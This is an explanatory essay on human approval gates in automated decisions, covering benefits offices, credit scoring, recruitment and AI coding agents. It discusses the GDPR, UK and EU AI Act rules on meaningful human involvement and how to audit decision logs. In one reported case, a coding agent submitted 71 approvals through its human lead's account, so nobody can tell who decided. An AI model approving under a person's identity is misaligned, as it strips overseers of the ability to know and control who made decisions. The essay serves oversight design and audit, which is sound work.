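# Stopping Automated Decisions for Human Input, and Checking from the Logs That the Input Was Meaningful

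## The pause for a human decision and what would make it meaningful

Organisations that automate decisions often keep one step for a person. A program works through a case, stops at a set point and shows a member of staff what it proposes to do. It waits for an answer, records it and continues as the answer allows. Welfare agencies, banks, insurers and employers use such pauses in decisions about claimants, borrowers, policyholders and applicants. Software companies use them with AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions on their own, so that an agent needs permission before doing something like changing a live product.

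A gate is a point where the process stops until a person, the reviewer, gives input. The system shows the reviewer its output, called the recommendation. While it waits, the system keeps a checkpoint, the saved state from which it later resumes. All the log entries from one pass through one gate form a decision record, and an auditor who arrives months later will usually have little other evidence.

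An invented benefits office will serve as a running example. A model reviews current claims and recommends stopping payment in 2,000 cases a month. Five reviewers handle these cases over 20 working days, each with five hours a day for the work. A case file is about 3,000 words long. Assume the model is wrong in 10% of its recommendations, so 200 claimants a month should keep their payments. A real office would not know this error rate in advance, but assuming it here lets us compare the errors reviewers catch with all the errors the model made.

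### Gate, veto window and later review

The office could involve its staff at different points. It could require a reviewer's approval before any payment stops. It could give the reviewer a veto window, a limited time to halt an action that otherwise goes ahead by itself, so that payment stops in five days unless someone objects. Or it could stop payment at once and have staff read a sample of past decisions at the end of the month. All of these could be described as human involvement, but they have different results when nobody acts. If all five reviewers fall ill for a fortnight, every claimant is still paid under the approval requirement, each stop takes effect after five days under the veto window, and staff doing the month-end review find payments that ended weeks ago.

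Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, put this difference in causal terms. A person's contribution is constitutive if the process can never produce an effective decision without it. They call this person a "human in the loop" and compare them to a gate. A contribution is corrective if the process produces its decision by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. They call this person a "human on the loop" and compare them to a switch.

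Because that definition uses the word "effective", a sign-off is constitutive whenever an output cannot take effect without it, however routine the sign-off has become. Someone who watches a veto window, sees nothing wrong and lets the time run out makes no causal difference to that particular decision. Baum and Laux still think such watching serves a purpose, since the watcher would have stopped a defective decision. But the logs look the same whether someone watched attentively or nobody was there, unless the system also records that someone opened the case.

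Engineers have long ranked these arrangements on a single scale. The best-known version, which the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, has ten levels of increasing machine authority. In the adapted version in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, and that the scale doesn't show this because it presents each step as a further increase in the same thing.

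The line between approval and veto does not depend on how long the veto window is. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces an earlier version of the scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, in which the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". That is much better for a reviewer than a restricted time, but in both versions the action goes ahead if nobody answers. The paper also collects criticisms of the scale, including that it has little empirical validation and lacks guidance on applying it to a given setting. Those are good reasons not to argue about whether a system sits at level 4 or level 5. The line between approval and veto is easier to apply because it depends on whether the software acts when nobody answers.

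Later review is also corrective, but more weakly. In what Baum and Laux call asynchronous review, a person reads the logs daily or weekly, and what they find changes how the system treats future cases. The benefits office could repay a claimant after discovering a mistake, but the claimant would have gone without the money until then. Later review differs from a veto window because it happens after the decision takes effect, however soon that is. An office that holds a month's decisions until someone signs the batch still has a gate. If the batch goes out on the last day of the month unless someone objects, the office has a veto window.

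All of this also depends on which decision is meant, so the description "a person decides" is incomplete unless it names the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its route by itself, so the same person is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. In the benefits office, the gate covers stopping payments but not choosing the 2,000 files. The model makes that choice alone, so a reviewer never sees a claimant whom the model wrongly passes over.

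### Why a gate may supply no oversight

Baum and Laux argue that a gate, which lets nothing happen without a human act, is not the strongest safeguard. Somebody who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop by definition but oversees nothing. They define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and is able to intervene when necessary, so that risks fall substantially. They regard this as a corrective role, exercised from outside the chain that produces the decision, whereas the reviewer at a gate is part of that chain. Familiarity with the work may make it harder for the reviewer to stand back and criticize it. They therefore argue that a corrective arrangement with real capacity to monitor may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

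The point about the click seems right whatever terms one uses. The claim that oversight has to come from outside the chain is closer to a stipulation. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, though they see a conflict in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote with many others, gives the example of a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-generated report on a single patient as real-time oversight. A reviewer at a gate does much the same thing. A gate also has an advantage over a veto window, because nobody loses their benefit if no reviewer turns up.

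That advantage disappears if the reviewers approve everything. The benefits office would then wrongly stop 200 payments a month, the same number as with no reviewers, and five staff members would be recorded as responsible for the errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that this is an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it.

Both groups propose adding people who are further removed from individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which looks at patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, a supervisor who notices that one reviewer has approved 400 recommendations out of 400 is doing systemic oversight. The supervisor may not be able to tell whether any of the 400 was wrong,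 but can see that someone should check.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Reviewers can fail at a gate in ways that look identical afterwards. Rubber-stamping is routinely approving recommendations without considering them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The two often go together, but a conscientious reviewer can read all of a 3,000-word file, notice a payslip that contradicts the model, and still conclude that the model must have picked up something they missed. This reviewer shows automation bias without rubber-stamping, and might have been helped by more confidence but not by more diligence.

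Good performance by the machine strengthens both habits. Tsamados and colleagues describe operators who trust a system more the longer it has done well, to the point of setting aside their own experienced judgment. The benefits office's model is right nine times in ten, so a new reviewer who carefully checks the first twenty files will probably find about two errors, and may reasonably start to wonder whether checking is worth the time.

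### Three questions to put to a decision record

Human input is meaningful when the person giving it has considered the case and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Data-protection and AI law have their own wording for this. To establish from decision records that input was meaningful, an auditor needs to find out whether a person acted before the decision took effect, whether that person examined the case, and whether their judgement could change the outcome.

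An auditor can easily check whether the reviewer answered before the system executed the decision. The system logs the reviewer's account, the answer and the time, and makes another entry when it executes the decision, so the auditor only has to compare the two times. However, the log identifies an account, which may not represent a person.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports a case of this at Bashi AI, a London start-up preparing for an audit of its security controls, where Manji is technical lead. The company required any change to the main copy of its code to pass an automated test and be approved from an account other than the author's. Manji used the stored records to recompute whether both conditions had held before each change went in, and on the exact version that went in. From 3 October 2026 they had held for all 263 changes, excluding those by an automatic updating tool.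 Yet 71 of the 263 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some approvals from that account relayed a decision he had made, and others he had left to the agent. He kept no record of which was which, and the platform stored them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, so nobody can now establish whether Manji or the agent decided each of the 71.

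It is much harder to log whether the reviewer examined the case, because examination is a mental act. A system can record that a file was open on a screen, but not whether the reviewer read it carefully. Manji asked his two engineers how they reviewed changes that agents had written. One chose the midpoint of a five-point scale when asked to agree or disagree with having read and understood every changed line. This engineer explained that review agents read the changes and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and made the decision. That may be a sensible division of labour, but an auditor could not have discovered it from the approvals, which look the same as those of someone who reads every line.

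Checking the arrangements around a human decision does not establish that the decision is meaningful either. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might ask whether the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust" the system. An organisation can truthfully tick that item after a short training session, but the tick does not show how the overseer handles actual cases. An empirical test has overseers work for a set period and measures whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues think this gives far better evidence, but it takes time and specialist skill, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Someone must also know which outputs are faulty, which can be disputed when the fault is unfairness,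 because definitions of fairness conflict.

Checking whether a reviewer's judgement could change the outcome is hard for another reason. A log records what happened, but the check depends on what would have happened if the reviewer had answered differently. If the benefits office's reviewers approve all 2,000 recommendations in a month, the records hold no evidence that the reject button works.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) formalise the question by treating the human as an oracle, a source of answers that a machine consults during its computation. A consultation is a "real query" if the possible answers lead to branches that do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Halting the machine does not count as an output. They use the term "trivial monitoring" for a set-up that consults the human but makes no real query, such as a route planner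 that offers the driver one route to accept or refuse. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, it makes a single real query at the end.

For Chiodo and colleagues an approve-or-reject gate is trivial, while for Baum and Laux the same gate makes the reviewer a necessary part of the decision. They disagree less than this suggests, because Baum and Laux ask whether the process can finish without the person, and Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the person can steer it to a different result. For the claimant in the benefits office, a rejection that keeps the payment running is a different result, and the one that matters. Chiodo and colleagues also grant that the power to halt can be a crucial safety role. Their test does show that the gate is limited, because a reviewer who believes the office should reduce a payment can only approve or reject stopping it, and neither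 is the right answer.

A gate can also accept an answer and lose part of it. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix that the engineer had tracked as a separate task. The platform stored two plain approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. The engineer had examined the work and decided in good time, but the precondition had no effect.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a gate as effective only if the reviewer's decision reaches a point of enforcement, so that rejecting or modifying an action changes what the process can do next. It recommends an audit, which is to follow a proposed action from start to finish, deliberately cause the failures the gate should handle, and check whether rejection blocks every path and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who draws a gate on a diagram,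 and concedes that strong evidence on human gates is lacking. The author's own approval queue, meant to reserve certain decisions for people, failed the audit.

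## What the law asks of the human input

The rules that govern a stopped payment depend on whether the reviewer's approval counts as meaningful. In the European Union, Britain and California, privacy law sets conditions on decisions that a machine makes alone. Those conditions don't apply if a person had real influence on the outcome, which regulators call meaningful human involvement or meaningful human intervention. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, even where a person signs every decision. An EU office using such a system therefore has to check whether its reviewers did enough to take each decision out of the privacy rules, and whether the system allowed them to oversee it properly.

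### Article 22 and the guidelines of 2018

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them, such as stopping a benefit, or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then give the person safeguards, which usually include the chance to have a human review the decision afterwards. To take a decision out of Article 22, a human has to contribute before it is final, because a later review doesn't make the original decision any less automated.

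Article 22 does not define how much human involvement is enough. The EU's data-protection authorities addressed this in guidelines known as WP251, the current version of which they adopted on 6 February 2018. Spain's authority, the AEPD, reproduces the key passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without influencing the result. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much people are involved, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of using personal data.

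WP251 gives an example of a decision that is not based solely on automated processing. An automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding. At the benefits office, a reviewer can do this by opening the payslips, but not by looking only at the model's score and its stated reasons. An auditor who wants to apply "all the relevant data" also needs to know which data were relevant, so the office would do well to list the documents a reviewer must consult for each type of case.

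In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation rely on a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The phrase "based solely on automated processing" would stay, so the proposal would change when a bank may decide without a reviewer but would not settle what a reviewer has to do. An auditor should check which wording was in force on the date of each decision.

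### When the score is already the decision

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to settle which step in a process counts as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to score how likely people are to repay, and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. After the data-protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be an automated decision.

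The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it found that producing the score was automated profiling. For the last condition, the effect on the applicant, it relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, who does not know how SCHUFA arrives at the score.

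Suppose the benefits office bought its recommendations from an outside supplier and its reviewers approved 1,990 of the 2,000 each month. After SCHUFA, the supplier could not rely on the reviewers' signatures to show that it makes no decisions, because the office may be drawing strongly on the supplier's recommendations. The judgment doesn't set an approval rate at which reliance counts as strong. It also contains no test an auditor could use to distinguish reviewers who defer to a model from reviewers who check it and usually find it right, and that distinction matters a great deal if the model is accurate.

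### Reviewers whose part was symbolic

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had closed several drivers' accounts by automated decision, even though employees had taken part. Uber's software had detected signs of fraud, and the company argued that employees in a specialist risk team had investigated the signs and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges held that the human part was not much more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown that the employees' work actually influenced the outcome. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge, and none of them had spoken with the drivers. Because the decisions were automated, the drivers were entitled to an explanation of them.

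On the same day, the court also treated the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola, another ride-hailing company, used in assigning rides as automated decisions, and Ola had to explain them to its drivers. The Uber judgment is more useful for judging a gate, because Uber had a review team and could describe its procedure, but lacked evidence of what the team had contributed to these particular decisions. If the benefits office answered an auditor with an organisation chart and a written procedure, it would be offering much the same evidence as Uber did.

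Uber has since faced a far larger case. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection authorities, reports that the Dutch authority found Uber had deactivated accounts automatically over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet confirmed the fine. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that in August the company called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved in such decisions. Given the 2023 judgment, it also matters what those people do.

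### Spain's four headings and the Dutch guide

The AEPD has turned the WP251 test into four headings that an auditor can investigate separately. Competence is the formal power to change the decision. A prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision cannot change it or the reoffending score behind it, so the officer's role doesn't count as human involvement in the decision. Preparation and training concerns the ability to evaluate the decision and understand the system's limits, which for an automated diagnosis requires a health professional in the relevant specialty. WP251 calls this ability "competence", so the word has different meanings in the two texts.

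To assess independence and diligence, the AEPD asks whether anything discourages reviewers from disagreeing with the system. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may not welcome staff who question it. It may cap the number of decisions they can dispute, or make disputing a decision burdensome. Reviewers and their supervisors may also defer to the system because they regard it as authoritative. The AEPD therefore recommends continuous review of the process, in some cases with more than one person supervising.

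The last heading, means, covers what a capable and independent reviewer still needs. The procedure must let them intervene before the decision applies to the person, which can be impossible if the person is about to board a flight. They need information about the individual and how the system reaches its results, along with any relevant facts the system left out. They also need suitable software and enough time for each decision. The AEPD illustrates the time requirement with a caseload too large for anyone to read.

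The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had raised the point about independence earlier. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO thought reviewers should be confident that they won't suffer for overriding a system. It also wanted regular monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions might count as solely automated. On this account, reviewers who agreed every time could still answer that concern with evidence of their assessment.

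In July 2025 the Dutch authority published a practical guide, announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The guide gives organisations examples and questions on people, technology and design, process, and governance. In the announcement, the authority warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the people assessing a case must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use. The guide covers only what makes human intervention meaningful and does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly.

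*Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (PPC Land, 2025) reported that the authority's March 2025 consultation draft proposed monitoring how often assessors reject the algorithm's results and testing assessors with misleading data. The July guide has replaced that draft, so an auditor who wants to cite either method as the authority's position would need to find it in the final text.

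In advice from October 2024, the Dutch authority also addressed the step before the gate, where the model picks the 2,000 files (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It accepted that public bodies may select cases automatically by risk, without a specific law, so that a person can then judge with meaningful intervention whether the individual should face consequences. The public body must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically.

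The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) had difficulty with this arrangement. Its policy response set out the authority's concerns, one of which was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. These failures are very different for the taxpayer, but the authority listed them as one concern. An office that reviews carefully but keeps poor records can therefore face the same criticism as one that doesn't review at all.

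### Britain: every case, before the decision applies

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. New Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated when nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. The rules are less strict than in the EU, because British organisations may generally take such decisions if they provide safeguards.

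The chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* in the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 lists criteria for the human input in automated decision-making, or ADM (ICO, 2026). The person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the ability to influence the decision and the discretion and authority to alter it. They should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO says this list is not exhaustive and wants people to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about someone.

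Ad hoc spot checks therefore don't meet the requirement, since the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. If a supervisor in the benefits office read 100 of the 2,000 files before payments stopped, they could have been meaningfully involved in at most 100 decisions. Likewise, if nobody opens a case before a veto window closes, nobody has reviewed that decision, even though someone could have stopped it. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because the designers do their work long before the decision about any particular person. Nor does merely typing in the data that the system processes.

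In the ICO's example of sufficient human involvement, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager does not need to investigate from scratch. The ICO also recognises that some automatic rules are not decisions by the system, such as a shop's refusal of payment cards that a person has already decided not to accept. In the benefits office, a fixed rule that payments end on a stated birthday would probably not count as a decision by the system either, but the model's evaluation of a claimant's circumstances would.

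### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about their hiring tools between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. Most of the employers thought the tools only supported decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report, the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

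Employers generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who went forward. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review everyone. The manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The rejections of red-rated applicants are solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button for each one and could have read every answer.

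So a single gate can produce meaningful input for some people and none for others. An average across all applicants would hide this, because reviewers' careful reading of successful candidates would raise the average. The benefits office could have the same problem if it showed reviewers a confidence level with each recommendation and they read only the uncertain files. An auditor should examine the records separately for each band of scores, especially the band where people lose something.

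The employers took part voluntarily and the chapter doesn't include the number that failed, so we can't infer from the finding how common the practice is among British employers. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Employers can comply either by ensuring meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or by accepting that the decisions are automated and providing the safeguards, which include letting candidates contest a decision and obtain human intervention.

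### The AI Act and California

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, and decisions on eligibility for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Articles 12, 19 and 26 also cover logs.

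Article 14 of the AI Act mostly concerns what the system and the organisation enable a person to do, whereas an auditor applying Article 22 of the GDPR checks what somebody did in a particular case. A benefits office could install a well-designed screen with a working reject button and still have reviewers who approve everything. Conversely, Article 14 doesn't generally require a system to stop for human input, so a person who watches a running system and can interrupt it may provide the oversight the Act calls for, while the individual decisions remain solely automated under the GDPR. The National Law Review article *Automated Decision-Making* notes that a system may be high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision, and that oversight must be "substantive rather than merely procedural".

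The Act does require a stop for human input in one use of AI, remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. Because the confirmations must be separate, the decision record needs an entry for each person, and it helps if the log can show that neither saw the other's answer before giving their own.

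These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the date for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. An auditor who examines the benefits office today can use Article 14 as a preview but cannot record a breach of it.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business avoids these rules if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to businesses, so a Californian counterpart of the benefits office would fall outside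 them.

### The criteria and the facts behind them

Put together, these tests give an auditor the following list.

| Criterion | Fact that someone has to show | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The reviewer answered before the decision took effect, while a different answer could still change it | UK, Spain |
| Coverage | A reviewer considered this person's case, and not just a sample of similar ones | UK |
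| Authority | The reviewer was allowed to reject or change the recommendation, and the process would have carried out the change | EU, UK, Spain, California, AI Act |
| Competence | On the date of the decision, the reviewer had the training to judge this type of case and knew the system's limits | EU, UK, Spain, California, AI Act |
| Relevant data | The reviewer had the relevant facts, including any the system did not use, and took them into account | EU, Netherlands, Spain, California; in part UK |
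| Independence | No target, penalty or instruction discouraged disagreement | Spain; the UK regulator in 2019 |
| Time and tools | The caseload and software allowed a proper look at each case | Spain, Netherlands |
| Actual influence | The reviewer's work affected the outcome, or would have if the reviewer had disagreed | EU, UK, Amsterdam Court of Appeal |
| Second confirmation | Two qualified people separately confirmed the match | AI Act, for remote biometric identification only |
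| Documentation | The organisation recorded who was involved, how and at what stage | EU, UK |

An auditor can establish some of these facts once per reviewer, from job descriptions, training records and access rights. Timing and coverage need a log entry for every case. The rows on relevant data and actual influence are the hardest to establish, because they depend on what the reviewer thought and what a rejection would have done. The Uber judgment and the tax administration's experience suggest that an organisation should expect to prove these points itself.

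### Where the regimes differ, and what binds

If the benefits office's reviewers rubber-stamped everything, the legal consequences would depend on where the office was. In the EU, the stopped payments would be unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. In Britain, the office could continue if it told claimants about the decisions, let them respond and contest the decisions, and offered human intervention. British law is stricter about automated decisions that rely on sensitive information such as health data, which a model for disability benefits might use. The office would then need explicit consent, or else the law would have to require or authorise the decision and a condition of substantial public interest would have to be met.

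The privacy rules also cover only decisions about people. An approval gate for software changes, like the one Manji audited at Bashi AI, normally falls outside them, though the same criteria are sensible there. On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents that handle personal data. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator cites human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging approach and expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk.

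Article 22, its British replacement, the AI Act and California's regulations are binding law. Courts throughout the EU must also follow the Court of Justice's interpretation in SCHUFA, while the Amsterdam judgments bind the parties and are persuasive elsewhere. WP251, the AEPD's headings and the Dutch guide are guidance. Several organisations asked about the Dutch guide's legal status during its consultation (*Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), and the Dutch authority describes the finished guide as practical and educational. A court may still find such texts convincing, but an auditor should cite a breach of Article 22 and use the guidance to explain it.

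The British criteria are still only draft guidance. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May and became the Information Commission on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its published timetable gives "Winter 2026" for the final text, and on 13 November it still described the guidance as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, ICO, 2026). It will withdraw the previous version only once the new one is final (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, ICO, 2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but courts will then have to take it into account in relevant proceedings.

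## Choosing where the process stops and checking that reviewers can keep up

A gate protects a claimant only if it comes before the payment stops, and only if the reviewer has time to read the file. The office decides both when it designs the process, by choosing where the software waits and how many cases each reviewer gets.

### Finding the last point before the effect

A team can choose the stopping points by listing every stage of the process in the order the software runs them, including stages that look like bookkeeping. Beside each stage, the team writes what it does outside the system (pay, refuse or report someone, delete or publish something) and how someone could undo it. The team then puts a gate at the last point before each action that significantly affects a person or that nobody can fully reverse. By then the process has gathered all the information it will use, so the reviewer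 judges the complete case, and no later stage can alter what the reviewer approved.

Suppose the benefits office's software compares all current claims with tax records and sends letters requesting payslips to claimants whose claims look doubtful. After 14 days, it marks those who haven't replied as uncooperative. The model then recommends stopping 2,000 payments, a reviewer answers, and the software stops the payments. The letter doesn't need a gate because a second letter can correct it. The reviewer's gate is in the right place, just before the payments stop.

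Marking a claimant as uncooperative is the awkward stage because it changes nothing outside the system, but if the office's rules stop payments to uncooperative claimants, the outcome is settled before the reviewer opens the case. A claimant whose letter went to an old address can then lose the payment even though a reviewer read the whole file and approved the decision in good faith. The office could add a gate before the mark, but it would take less work to show the final reviewer where the letter went and let the reviewer remove the mark.

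An early filter can also decide cases by keeping them from reaching the gate. If the office's software rejects 300 of 1,000 new applications as incomplete and passes 700 to reviewers, the decision records will show a reviewer for each of the 700. An auditor finds the other 300 only by comparing how many applications entered the process with how many reached the gate. As in the SCHUFA case, an earlier stage has in effect made the decision. The Dutch authority's acceptance of automatic selection doesn't cover this filter, because no person judges the 300.

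Sometimes the last point before a decision takes effect leaves no time for review, as with the AEPD's traveller about to board a flight. The benefits office can postpone the date a payment stops. An airline can't hold the plane for every passenger, so it would have to stop the process for review earlier and accept that the reviewer will know less.

### The capacity sum

Anyone can check before launch whether a gate has enough reviewer time. The number of reviews per month times the minutes each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' total minutes in that month.

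The office's five reviewers have 30,000 minutes a month between them. At 20 cases a day each, they have 15 minutes per case. Reading a 3,000-word file at 240 words a minute takes about 12.5 minutes, which leaves two and a half minutes to weigh the model's reasons, look anything up and decide. The office is therefore already close to its limit. If one reviewer is away for the month, the average falls to 12 minutes per case, less than the reading time. If all 2,000 cases arrive in the first week and the office wants them cleared by Friday, each gets under four minutes.

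At 6,000 cases a month, each reviewer has 60 a day and five minutes for each. In that time, a reviewer can read 1,200 words, or 40% of the file. To give each case 15 minutes again, the office would need 15 reviewers.

The AEPD gives a more extreme case of a person who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. To read them all in an eight-hour day with no other duties, the person would have to get through about 21 pages a minute. At 300 words a page and the same reading speed, one report takes a little over two hours, so the person could read about four of the 100.

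The office should therefore cap the number of cases that reach the gate or add reviewers. It should set a minimum time per case, derive the monthly cap from it and decide in advance what happens to cases above the cap. Those cases can wait at the gate while the claimants keep their payments. Managers will feel pressure to clear the queue, so the cap needs to be a written rule that a supervisor can't quietly suspend in a busy month. Passing this test shows only that careful review was possible, so the office also needs to check the log to see whether reviewers used the time.

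### Four gating policies

The office could also reach 6,000 reviews with no extra claimants if it put gates at three stages: the choice of files, the uncooperative mark and the final stop. The review workload therefore depends on the number of gates as well as the number of cases. The table compares four policies for the office's 2,000 recommendations, 200 of which are wrong. It assumes that 800 cases fall above a risk threshold and contain 140 of the errors, and that the sample is 100 randomly chosen cases, each held until someone has read it.

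| Policy | Reviews a month | Hours needed at 15 minutes each (500 available) | Wrong recommendations that come before a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at each of three stages | 6,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Gate at the final decision only | 2,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Gate above a threshold | 800 | 200 | 140 |
| Gate on a random sample | 100 | 25 | About 10 |

Checking at several stages can stop early mistakes from spreading. A process of ten steps, each 90% reliable, gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks on AI agents as a scheduling problem. At each one, the user confirms whether the work so far is correct. If it isn't, the user returns to the last approved step, inspects the later steps in order until they find the first error, and corrects it. The agent then redoes the rest. More frequent checks add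 confirmation time but shorten the search for the error and reduce the work to redo. The chance that the first error falls at a given step is the chance that all the steps since the last check succeeded, multiplied by the chance that this one fails. An algorithm uses these probabilities and the time each activity takes to find the schedule with the lowest expected time, working backwards from the last step.

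In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks, once with the algorithm's checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

This is good evidence against checking only at the end when redoing work after a mistake takes a long time. It is weaker evidence about a gate that protects claimants, because the model minimises the user's time and doesn't account for harm. The model also assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether it is right, but in the team's preliminary study, with eight people and 40 trials, participants missed an existing error in five trials. The experiment didn't include a version with a check at every step, though one participant in the preliminary study said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job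 alone.

A single gate at the final decision costs the office a third as much as three gates, and everyone who stands to lose a payment still gets a reviewer. It works if the final reviewer can reopen findings from earlier stages, such as the mark for being uncooperative. Otherwise, the software has already decided the case before the reviewer reads it.

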